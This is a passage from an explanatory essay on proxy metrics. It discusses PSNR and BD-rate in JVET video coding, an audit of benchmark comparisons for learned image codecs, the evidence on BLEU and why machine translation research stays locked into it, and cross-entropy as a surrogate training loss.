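Content-adaptive QP would do badly in a PSNR comparison anyway. Suppose the block in the earlier example shows gravel and a second block shows clear sky. The sky block has a distortion of 150 with 20 bits or 100 with 40 bits. At λ = 4, the encoder gives the extra 20 bits to the gravel, where each bit removes 5 units of distortion, rather than to the sky, where each removes 2.5. The two blocks together then take 60 bits and have a distortion of 450. Giving the extra bits to the sky would also take 60 bits but leave a distortion of 500, which lowers PSNR by about 0.5 dB. Viewers might well prefer this second version, because errors are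 easier to see in clear sky than in gravel. But the first version has the least squared error possible for 60 bits, so moving bits to where viewers notice errors more cannot raise PSNR.

The encoder could choose the other version with the same method if it multiplied the squared error in the sky by 3. The totals would then be 750 for the first version and 700 for the second, and the weighted errors would still add up block by block. JVET already reports a weighted PSNR for video with high dynamic range. Rate-distortion optimisation therefore allows some perceptual tuning, as long as the encoder can fix the weights in advance.

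The exclusion is more of a problem for normative tools that only help in a perceptually tuned encoder. One example would be a way to signal QP changes between blocks using fewer bits. The AV2 conditions set the QP by frame type, regardless of what the video shows, so this tool would have few changes to signal in the test and would save almost no bits. A proposer might therefore be unable to demonstrate a useful tool under the official conditions.

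Film grain is random, so it takes many bits to compress. With film grain synthesis, an encoder can remove the grain and send a short description, from which the decoder generates new grain of the same kind. As with the picture of hair, including the new grain doubles the squared error compared with leaving grain out, so the picture's PSNR is 3 dB lower, even if everything else in both versions is perfect. AV1 still includes film grain synthesis, so a tool that PSNR penalises can enter a standard, but its supporters have to argue for it on other evidence. JVET covers grain in a separate technical report and in optional metadata, and Ohm notes a plan to add quality metrics for grain to one of JVET's software packages.

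### When JVET asks viewers

JVET is now preparing a successor to VVC, with an official goal based on what people see. *Use cases and requirements for next-generation video coding standard beyond VVC capability* (2026), an approved document from VCEG, the ITU's video coding group, requires a "substantial bit rate reduction at similar subjective quality" compared with VVC.

In July 2026 JVET issued a call for proposals. According to MPEG, the alliance of ISO and IEC working groups that includes JVET, laboratories will run formal viewing tests on the proposals as well as objective measurements. Most of the test videos, which fall into seven categories, are new to standardisation work, so developers cannot have spent years tuning codecs to them. TVBEurope's *What will be the next video standard?* reported that registration closed on 1 September. The main submissions are due by the end of October.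 JVET will evaluate the results in Brisbane in January 2027, and plans a first test model for the second half of that year and a finished standard by the end of 2029.

MPEG thinks this is probably the largest effort ever to start a video standard. By July, nine laboratories had expressed interest in running the tests. According to Ohm's notes, some test cases may be left out if nine are too few for the number of proposals.

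Viewers also took part in the preceding stage, a call for evidence that better compression was possible. JVET evaluated the responses at its October 2025 meeting, and the company Ofinno writes that the comparison used viewing as well as other measures. Viewers judge video again after a standard is complete, in what JVET calls verification tests, but these come too late to influence the choice of tools. For example, the ITU approved the first version of VVC in August 2020, and the verification test plan on JVET's document list was still a draft that October.

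Between these stages, engineers add and refine tools one at a time. The evidence for these changes in JVET's documents is mostly PSNR-based BD-rate, along with running time. Ohm's notes report these measures for the Enhanced Compression Model, an experimental codec that collects candidate tools. In the random access configuration, its BD-rate saving over VVC's reference software is 27.62% for brightness, up from 27.55% for the previous version. The notes give separate figures for the two colour components. For tools based on neural networks, the software group's tables also include MS-SSIM.

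No panel of viewers could see a 0.07-point improvement, or reliably detect the 0.5% and 0.7% gains that the notes give for two recent neural tools. Yet a standard consists largely of such gains. If savings multiply, a hundred tools that each save 0.3% reduce the bitrate by 26%. A committee that waited for viewers to notice each tool would reject nearly all of them. PSNR can measure these small gains, which is probably the best reason to use it during development, but this precision doesn't make it accurate. A tool that saves 0.3% by PSNR while making the picture imperceptibly worse would also pass, and the combined damage from many such tools could be visible.

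The choice of metric can change how attractive a tool looks. One neural filter in JVET's tables saves 4.91% of the bitrate by PSNR compared with the standard neural configuration, while a smaller network that generates extra frames for prediction saves 1.44%. By MS-SSIM, the savings are 4.03% and 2.08%. The filter's saving drops from 3.4 times the smaller network's to 1.9 times, which matters to a committee because the filter also takes far longer to decode.

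### How far the defence of PSNR reaches

PSNR is easy to reproduce, so when one organisation proposes a tool to JVET, another usually reruns the software to check the figures. At the July meeting, for example, Huawei engineers checked results from InterDigital and Wuhan University. Repeating a viewing test would be a less conclusive check, because a second panel would give somewhat different ratings.

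In *Scope of Validity of PSNR in Image/Video Quality Assessment* (2008), Quan Huynh-Thu and Mohammed Ghanbari found that PSNR was a valid indicator of quality as long as the content and codec type stayed the same. When they compared different videos, its correlation with viewers' ratings fell sharply. One video may look good at 35 dB and another poor, but raising the PSNR of the same video from 33 to 35 dB with the same codec usually improves the picture.

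BD-rate meets the first condition, since it compares codecs on the same video. Whether it meets the second depends on the coding tool. A more compact way of storing motion data reduces the bits without changing the picture, so any quality metric would work. A slightly better predictor probably leaves smaller errors of the same kind. But a filter that smooths the picture, or a neural network that redraws part of it, can change the type of error, and then equal PSNR no longer guarantees that the results look equally good. The defence therefore holds for many of the small steps in developing a codec. It is weaker for the sum of those steps, and weaker still for comparing a conventional codec with a neural one, which is one reason to show both to viewers in January.

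### What learned codecs inherited

Neural networks can also compress pictures without the hand-designed tools of a standard. Developers usually train such a network to minimise D + λR, the same formula that a conventional encoder applies to each block. The network does not choose among options block by block, so its D need not be a sum of per-block distortions. Some developers use MS-SSIM as D, but MSE remains common.

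*LIC-Audit* (Fu, Liang et al., 2026), a study of learned image codecs trained on MSE, reports that papers on new methods typically claim BD-rate savings of only a few percent over the previous best, measured by PSNR against VTM, the reference software for VVC. The field thus adopted the training objective, metric, summary figure and baseline of video coding, but not the practice of having a committee make everyone measure the same way.

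In the audit, Fu and colleagues collected 353 published curves of bitrate against PSNR and reran eight public codecs under common rules. On CLIC Pro, a set of 41 photographs, the VTM baselines used by different groups differed by up to 3.56 percentage points of BD-rate. Even two runs labelled VTM-9.1 differed by 1.50 points on another set. When Fu and colleagues recomputed the scores with a single baseline and quality range, 10 of 55 pairs of methods on CLIC Pro reversed order.

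The codecs HPCM and CMIC show how much the details matter. On Tecnick, a set of 100 images, HPCM's published saving over VTM is 22.20% and CMIC's is 21.34%, but against different versions of VTM. Direct comparisons gave other answers:

| Comparison on Tecnick | Bitrate of CMIC relative to HPCM at equal PSNR |
|---|---|
| Published curves | −2.33% |
| Both codecs run again, with the same rules for bits and PSNR | −1.28% |
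| As above, with the same padding for both | +0.95% or +1.24%, depending on the padding |

Padding is the extra pixels that the software adds at an image's edges because the network accepts only certain sizes. Tecnick images measure 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. HPCM pads each side to a multiple of 256, which gives 1,280 by 1,280 and adds 14% more pixels. CMIC pads to a multiple of 64 and adds less than 3%. This difference alone reverses the ranking. Fu and colleagues recommend letting each codec use its own padding in the main comparison, because a user's compressed files would include those bits too.

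Developers also measured results differently. Some measured the size of the compressed file, while others used the network's estimate of that size. Some computed PSNR before rounding pixel values to whole numbers, and others computed it afterwards. None of the eight releases stated all of its rules. Fu and colleagues stress that they found no error in any paper, since each of these choices is legitimate by itself.

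The test sets add uncertainty too. Kodak, a popular set, has only 24 images. If a paper publishes only averages, the audit's cautious estimate is that results on Kodak cannot establish a difference smaller than about 2.15%. Detecting a gain of one percentage point with 80% probability would take about 227 images. This casts doubt on claims about which of the latest codecs is ahead, but not on long-term progress, which is much larger. The best published codec on Kodak needed 2.58% more bitrate than VTM in 2020 and 18.95% less in 2025.

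Even where the measurements match, the leads partly depend on PSNR. When Fu and colleagues scored the same decompressed images with MS-SSIM instead of PSNR, the typical gap between HPCM and four of its rivals shrank from 2.54 to 1.05 points, though HPCM kept its place in most comparisons.

Fu and colleagues respond by standardising how researchers compute BD-rate and PSNR. They provide fixed quality ranges, rules for counting bits and a public leaderboard. They leave out perceptual metrics because these would need their own calibrated protocol. This system lets developers compare a new codec with all the earlier ones without rerunning VTM, but only by reporting PSNR.

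## Comparability between papers: BLEU in machine translation

Machine translation researchers still use the metric BLEU so that they can compare new work with old, much as developers of learned codecs use PSNR, although no standards committee requires BLEU. The case is unusually well documented because researchers have tested BLEU against millions of human judgements and counted how many papers in the field rely on it.

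### How BLEU works and why it spread

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with a human reference translation. Suppose the reference is "the minister did not attend the meeting on Monday". A program lists every sequence of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the machine's version, and works out what share of each length also occurs in the reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains nothing by writing "the" ten times. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares,

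BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well with a few safe words. It equals 1 if the machine's version is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the machine's version. Here are two candidates:

| | "the minister did attend the meeting on Monday" | "the minister missed the meeting on Monday" |
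|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 8 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The candidate that reverses the meaning scores far higher than the correct one, by 24 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. However, researchers seldom apply BLEU to a single sentence. They normally add up the counts over a whole test set, where some of these scoring errors cancel out. Some test sets also supply several references, so that more wordings count as correct.

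BLEU spread because human evaluation was slow and expensive, while a program could compute BLEU in moments after every change to a system. Papineni and colleagues also found that its scores for five Chinese-to-English systems agreed with human judgements. Developers soon made BLEU the training objective as well as the evaluation metric. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, published in 2003, for tuning a statistical translation system directly to raise its BLEU score. By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), researchers expected translation papers to use BLEU.

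### Evidence that BLEU misranks systems

In 2006, four years after BLEU appeared, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn published the first thorough critique of it, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They pointed out that BLEU checks word order only within sequences of up to four words. One can therefore cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words do not appear together in any reference, and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. They did this with an 18-token machine translation. Ten of its 17 pairs of neighbouring words appeared in a reference, so cutting at the other seven gave eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 possible orders. One of these contains the words "which will he was, when taken" and scores the same as the original.

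No real system would produce such a sentence, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked at a competition. In the 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards institute, the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers without access to the Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each entry conveyed, but for 87% when the edited entry was excluded. The other six entries all came from the same type of statistical system, and most had used BLEU in training.

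Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that BLEU is valid only for comparing similar systems, much as PSNR is most reliable for one video and one type of codec. They tested this by comparing Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with a statistical system deliberately weakened by training it on 1/64 of the available data. The weakened system still had a slightly higher BLEU score. But when three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, Systran did far better than its BLEU score suggested.

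An unusual system can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings, as a wide spread of quality does. Suppose four good systems have human ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and BLEU scores of 31, 33, 30 and 32. The correlation is zero. Adding one very poor system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15 raises the correlation to 0.99, although BLEU orders the four good systems no better than before. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) removed such outliers from published evaluations of metrics and found that some metrics then correlated negatively with human judgement. They also found that in a quarter of cases where two systems differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, which most researchers would consider a large gap, people saw no significant difference or preferred the lower-scoring system.

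A year later, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft published a much larger test, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021). They used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. Microsoft had collected the ratings from 2018 to 2021 to check its own translation models. Paid bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text. They did not see a reference translation, so they had no reason to favour translations that resembled one. Developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, so Kocmi and colleagues measured how often each metric scored the raters' preferred system higher.

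| Metric | Correct choices, all 3,344 pairs | Correct choices, 1,717 pairs with a clear human preference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. The older chrF resembles BLEU but counts sequences of characters instead of words. Among the pairs with a clear human preference, BLEU scored the worse system higher in 203, and by at least 1.3 points in half of those. Researchers had long treated a lead of one or two points as reliable. On transcripts of parliamentary debates, BLEU ranked the systems correctly in 61.5% of 78 pairs, and COMET did so in 93.6%.

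### Whether BLEU held back better systems

A metric that ranks the wrong system higher in a quarter of comparisons could do lasting harm if developers use it to decide which ideas to abandon. Microsoft's developers had sent a new model to human raters only if its BLEU score had improved. Kocmi and colleagues looked for signs of this harm by comparing two groups of system pairs. The first group paired successive Microsoft models, which had been screened with BLEU. The second paired a Microsoft model with an outside system, and these pairs had not been screened that way.

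| Metric | Correct choices, successive Microsoft models (161 pairs) | Correct choices, Microsoft against an outside system (246 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| COMET | 98.1% | 98.4% |

BLEU did better than every other metric on the pairs of models that had been screened with BLEU, and worse than most on the other pairs. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that BLEU had influenced development and that Microsoft had rejected models people would have preferred. They called their evidence indirect and offered another explanation, that any metric may easily distinguish models that pass a BLEU screening from their predecessors. In their abstract, they wrote less cautiously that relying on BLEU alone "impeded the development of improved models".

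The figures are weaker evidence than they look. If the newer model in each screened pair had the higher BLEU score, then BLEU's accuracy on those pairs is the share of newer models that people also preferred. A result of 99.4% then means that the models that passed were almost always real improvements, but it does not show how many good models BLEU blocked. To measure that, the study would have needed raters to judge the rejected models too.

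### How many papers rely on it

For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino read 769 papers from the field's main conferences between 2010 and 2020. They found that 98.8% of the papers used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other metric or a human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. Meanwhile, researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics that their inventors said agreed better with human judgement. Of these metrics, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences other than the one that introduced them.

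Marie and colleagues assumed that authors kept using BLEU to compare their work with earlier papers, or because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. They also found signs of pressure from reviewers. One conference reviewer in 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave scores for a rival metric, METEOR, but not for BLEU.

BLEU scores from different papers were often not comparable. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier publications instead of running the older systems again. But a BLEU score depends on how the scoring program splits text into words and treats punctuation. When Marie and colleagues varied these settings, the score of one Japanese-to-English system ranged from 25.5 to 27.8 for the same translations, a larger difference than the improvements many papers claimed. SacreBLEU, released in 2018, standardizes the settings, but even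 in 2020, papers that copied scores did not always use it. The audit of learned image codecs found the same problem with BD-rates that different groups had computed against different baselines.

Machine translation papers kept using BLEU after COMET arrived in 2020. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) checked 345 translation papers from two leading conferences between 2020 and 2023 in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*. BLEU appeared in 341 of them and COMET in 36. Fewer than a quarter reported any metric based on a neural network.

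*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) is a wider and more recent survey, which used language models to read 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three models independently recorded whether each paper involved text generation and how it evaluated the results, and a fourth model checked the majority answer against the paper. The survey then kept 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. On a sample of 110 papers, the final answers matched those of human annotators in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the question, while two human annotators agreed with each other in 80% to 92%.

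Yang and colleagues found BLEU in 81.5% of translation papers, and in 87.4% of those that dealt only with translation. COMET has been the second most common metric since 2022. Yang and colleagues call the pattern "metric inertia" because authors usually report newer metrics alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. The drop from 98.8% in Marie and colleagues' survey to 81.5% may be partly real, but the two surveys had different criteria for including papers. Marie and colleagues included only papers that compared the quality of at least two translation systems, whereas Yang and colleagues included any paper that language models classed as being about translation.

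Researchers in neighbouring fields have taken up new methods quickly. Across all 3,334 papers, the share that prompted a language model to rate texts rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share that included human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. However, after adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with language-model ratings were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation. Hardly any translation papers used such ratings before 2025.

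Yang and colleagues found that only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge, or 37.4%, reported checking it against people. Those 254 are under 8% of all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to check. Yang and colleagues also give a figure of 16%, which is the share of all 2025 papers that reported a check. Since 46% of the 2025 papers used a judge, roughly a third of those that used one reported checking it, close to the 37.4% for the whole period.

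### Why no author switches first

An author can know that BLEU is the poorer metric and still lose by abandoning it. Suppose that each paper reports a single metric, and that a metric's value to an author is its validity plus 4 times the share of papers that use it. Let the old metric have a validity of 2 and the new one 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives work:

| Share of papers using the new metric | Value of the old metric | Value of the new metric |
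|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 5 |
| 12.5% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 100% | 2 | 9 |

When everyone uses the old metric, each author gets a payoff of 6, and anyone who switches alone gets 5. If all of them switched together, each would get 9. This is called lock-in: an inferior option survives because each user gains from doing what the others do. If a share s of authors uses the new metric, it gives each of them 5 + 4s, while the old metric gives each of its users 2 + 4(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal at the tipping point, s = 12.5%. Authors do better to switch once the share is above that, but to return to the old metric while it is below.

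In practice, an author can report both metrics. Suppose the extra computation and table space reduce the benefit by 0.2. The first author to report both keeps the full comparability of the old metric and gains the validity of the new one, for a total of 5 + 4 − 0.2 = 8.8 instead of 6, without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Dropping the old metric later would recover only the 0.2, and the author could no longer compare results with papers that report nothing else. With these numbers, dropping it is worthwhile only when such papers make up less than 5% of those the author wants to compare with. Nobody can add the new metric to the two decades of papers already published, so the model predicts that authors will report it alongside the old one, as they have done with COMET and BLEU.

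The model explains the years before COMET less well. A second metric was just as easy to compute in 2019, yet the share of papers reporting only BLEU was rising. One reason may be that the available alternatives were only slightly better. A second metric can also contradict the first. In a 2020 competition cited by Marie and colleagues, one Japanese-to-English system led another by 1.1 BLEU points, but chrF and the human evaluation both ranked the other system higher. An author who reported only BLEU could have claimed a clear win for the first system.

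Authors may gain little from a more valid metric, even if the field as a whole gains a lot. Reiter writes that many researchers feel pressure to publish many papers and that reviewers often show little interest in whether a metric is valid, which encourages "quick and dirty" evaluations. This is one experienced researcher's judgement, not a survey, but the model can illustrate its effect. Suppose authors receive only a tenth of the benefit of validity, so that it is worth 0.2 to them for the old metric and 0.5 for the new one. Reporting both then gains an author 0.3 but takes effort worth 0.2, so it is hardly worth the trouble. If each paper reports one metric, the tipping point rises from 12.5% to about 46%.

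### Is BLEU a proven case of lock-in?

Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about how often lock-in does real harm. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the standard keyboard layout became dominant because of accidents in the early history of typewriters. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when competing technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, early chance events can decide which one wins, and the winner may not be the best. Economists call this dependence on early events path dependence.

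Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor, and argued that proven cases of lock-in to an inferior product are rare. If a switch would benefit users by more than it costs, someone can usually profit by organising it, for instance by selling the better product to early users at a low price. Proving harm requires showing that a better option was available at the time and that the gain from switching would have exceeded the cost.

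For most of BLEU's history, the field would have gained something by moving to chrF, but probably not much. Kocmi and colleagues combined the results of yearly evaluations of metrics and found no year in which BLEU agreed with human judgement better than chrF did, but the difference was sometimes tiny. The average correlations were 0.959 for chrF and 0.955 for BLEU in 2018, and 0.948 and 0.906 in 2019. In their own data, chrF chose the right system only one percentage point more often than BLEU.

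The case for lock-in is stronger after 2020, when anyone could download COMET, which beat BLEU by almost nine percentage points. Researchers give their metrics away, so nobody could profit from organising the switch in the way Liebowitz and Margolis describe. Reviewers and conference organisers could have coordinated it instead, and some tried. The report on a 2022 evaluation of metrics had "Stop using BLEU" in its title. Even so, COMET was already the second most common metric that year, which looks more like a slow transition than lock-in. Cavalin and colleagues' low count for COMET also includes papers from 2020, most of which could not have used it.

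Lock-in to an inferior metric explains only part of BLEU's survival. Cavalin and colleagues note that neural metrics cover only about a hundred languages, while thousands of others have too little text to train one. Researchers who work on those languages need a metric that compares strings, but this need doesn't favor BLEU over chrF, which also works for any language. BLEU clearly outlasted better metrics, but nobody has measured how many good systems it caused developers to reject, so whether it did much harm is unproven.

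### BLEU as a historical yardstick

Some researchers defend BLEU because it lets them compare new results with older ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) calls it essential for placing new research within the existing literature, and notes that almost all translation papers reported it until recently. He also considers it good at identifying poor translations and large improvements. He used BLEU in the thesis's earlier experiments but, following the advice of Kocmi and colleagues, made COMET the main metric in the later ones. This makes the later results more reliable but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

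Even an improved version of BLEU would produce scores that can't be compared with the BLEU scores in earlier papers. Cavalin and colleagues scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores, instead of adding up the n-gram counts over the whole test set. On three language pairs from a 2023 evaluation, this raised the average correlation with expert ratings of the systems from 0.425 to 0.776, compared with 0.923 for COMET. The improvement may not hold elsewhere, since this is a single dataset and other evaluations have found much higher correlations for ordinary BLEU.

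Kocmi and colleagues suggest that authors publish their systems' translations of public test sets along with the paper. Anyone could then compare old and new systems using any metric, including ones developed later, so papers would not all have to report the same one. For older systems whose translations nobody kept, researchers have only the published scores, which are mostly BLEU.

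## Trainability: cross-entropy in place of the task

Translation researchers could have compared their systems with a better metric than BLEU, but someone training a neural network often has to use a proxy. Suppose a developer wants a program that names the animal in a photograph. Accuracy, the share of photographs the program labels correctly, matches her goal well and is very easy to compute, but she can't train the network on it directly. She normally trains it on cross-entropy instead and checks the accuracy afterwards.

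### Accuracy has no slope

A neural network has millions or billions of parameters. At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a fox a probability of 0.40 for "fox" and 0.45 for "dog", so its answer is "dog". A small change to the parameters raises the probability of "fox" to 0.401. The answer is still "dog", so accuracy stays the same and its slope is zero. This is true for almost every setting of the parameters. Accuracy changes only when the probabilities of two labels cross, and there it jumps, so its slope is undefined. An algorithm that followed the gradient of accuracy would therefore never change the parameters.

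A program can still optimise such a measure by trying out values when there are few parameters, but this is impractical with a million. The 2003 method for tuning translation systems on BLEU could try out values because it adjusted only a small set of weights.

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Even a tiny improvement in p changes the loss. Raising p from 0.40 to 0.401, for example, lowers it from 0.916 to 0.914. The network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss has a simple slope with respect to each score, which is p − 1 for the correct label and the label's own probability for any other. With p = 0.40, training pushes the correct label's score up with a strength of 0.60 and the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.60. It keeps pushing after the network's answer is correct,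 because p is still below 1.

However, a lower cross-entropy does not always mean a better answer:

| | Fox (correct) | Dog | Cat | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Right | 0.916 |
| Network B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | Wrong | 0.713 |

If every photograph came out like this, A would always be right and B always wrong, yet B would have the lower loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, whereas the model's answer also depends on the highest probability among the wrong labels. Cross-entropy also takes the logarithm of the probability, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. A correct label with a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, about as much as ten correct labels with a probability of 0.5 combined.

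### What a surrogate loss guarantees

A loss that an algorithm minimises in place of the measure of interest is called a surrogate loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out how far minimising one also reduces the error rate. Let R be a classifier's error rate and R* the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. Let S be its average surrogate loss and S* the lowest possible value. They proved that

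ψ(R − R*) ≤ S − S*,

where ψ is a function that one can calculate from the formula for the loss. For cross-entropy with two labels, it follows that

R − R* ≤ √(2(S − S*)).

A classifier whose loss is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore has an error rate within 20 percentage points of the best possible. To guarantee 2 points instead, the loss must be within 0.0002, which is a hundred times closer to the minimum for a guarantee ten times as tight. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that this square-root relationship holds near zero for smooth surrogate losses in general.

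The guarantee requires that there are only two labels and that the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that whenever one label is more probable than the other, any prediction that minimises the expected loss picks the more probable label. Cross-entropy meets this second condition. Bartlett and colleagues also compared each classifier with the best of all possible functions, as if the developer could choose any function.

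Real models are more limited, so the lowest loss they can reach may be well above S*, in which case the bound is too loose to be useful. If the developer could choose only between networks A and B, minimising cross-entropy would give her the one that is always wrong. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, discuss earlier work suggesting that calibration can be of limited value for restricted classes of models. In experiments from 2013 that Zhong cites, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found that some losses without the general guarantee did much better than one that had it. Zhong derives bounds for particular classes of models, including for cross-entropy with many labels, but these bounds contain correction terms that depend on how well the class can fit the data.

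### Predicting the next token

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. For a text of T tokens, the training loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so lowering the loss makes the training texts more probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

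The method needs no annotators because the text supplies the correct answer at every position. A document of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 predictions to learn from, while a mark for a finished essay gives one number and doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference by rewriting cross-entropy as a form of reinforcement learning. The model draws one token and receives a reward of 1/p if it matches the text, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and zero otherwise. A correct token with a probability of 0.01 would earn a reward of 100, but the model would draw it only about once in a hundred draws. Cross-entropy training computes the average effect of all these draws exactly, so the model can learn a token that it would almost never have drawn.

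Next-token training also runs in parallel. The whole text is available from the start, so a transformer, the usual type of language model, can make all 1,000 predictions in one pass while a mask hides the later tokens from each position. When the model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next. Any method that trains on the model's own writing therefore includes this slower step.

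### A forecast that serves many goals

Cross-entropy has a statistical advantage as well: it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. If q is the true distribution of the next token and p the model's, the expected loss is

−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first term on the right, the entropy of q, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p = q. Suppose the next word in a financial report is "rose" 70% of the time and "fell" otherwise. A model that gives "rose" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611. Overstating the probability as 0.9 raises the loss to 0.765, and understating it as 0.5 raises the loss to 0.693. Accuracy is 70% whether the model gives "rose" a probability of 0.7 or 0.9.

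The main defence of cross-entropy is that a model of the true probabilities can serve any goal, because a user can add a decision step that accounts for her own costs. If a bank loses ten times as much from a missed fraud as from a false alarm, it should investigate any payment with a probability of fraud above 1/11. A bank that loses the same amount from either error should investigate only those above 1/2, but it can use the same model. Cross-entropy also avoids the blurred images that squared error causes, because a model can give dark hair and light background a probability of 1/2 each instead of predicting their average.

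The defence fails if the training data do not match the goal. A perfect model of web text would repeat a popular misconception as often as people write it. The user wants to know what is true, and a decision step can't recover that from a model of what people write.

Cross-entropy also fails when the model only approximates the data. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical corpus that mentions the red shoes of brand A 1,000 times as often as the blue shoes of brand B. A model may learn to associate "shoes are" with "red" and ignore the brand. The paper attributes this to the way next-token prediction fits an unbalanced corpus, but the imbalance is only part of the reason, since a perfect model of the corpus would still connect brand B with blue. The mistake also adds very little to the loss. A model that ignores the brand and predicts the overall frequencies has an average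 loss of only 0.008 on the colour word, compared with zero for a perfect model, so a model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by learning something else.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct such errors with further training on facts. They compared ordinary next-token training with a preference loss, which raises the probability of the true answer relative to false answers to which the model assigns high probability. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure subjects.

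| Model | Before | Next-token loss | Preference loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 15.7% | 50.2% |

The preference loss alone made all three models worse on PopQA but better on a second dataset. Combining it with the ordinary loss gave the highest accuracy on both. In the two Qwen models, the ordinary loss accounted for about two thirds of the gain, so much of their improvement came from more training on rare facts.

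### Training on whole translations

Translation researchers tried for years to train neural networks on the quality of complete sentences. In training, a network predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it must continue from its own words, which may already contain a mistake. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Their method, MIXER, starts with ordinary cross-entropy training. The network then writes the last few words of each translation itself and is rewarded according to the BLEU score of the result. As training continues, it writes more of the sentence. On a small German-to-English task, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7.

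Shiqi Shen and colleagues applied another method, minimum risk training, to neural translation in 2016. The network produces several translations of a sentence, and a metric such as BLEU gives each one an error. The training loss is the average error, weighted by the network's probabilities. If three translations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and errors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.46. Moving 0.1 of probability from the worst translation to the best lowers it to 0.42. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the average has a usable slope, which the metric lacks.

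These methods optimised BLEU, which is itself flawed. Google's translation team also refined its system with reinforcement learning. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that this raised the BLEU score but did not improve ratings in human evaluation.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Leshem Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward was responsible for the gains. They proved that a common version of minimum risk training does not optimise the expected reward, and argued that other methods would take impractically long unless the network already gave the right translation one of the highest probabilities. When they gave every translation the same reward, BLEU improved by a similar amount. They suspected that training had mainly raised the probability of translations that were already the most probable.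 Samuel Kiegeland and Julia Kreutzer disputed this a year later, with experiments in which the scale of the reward and the amount of exploration made a clear difference.

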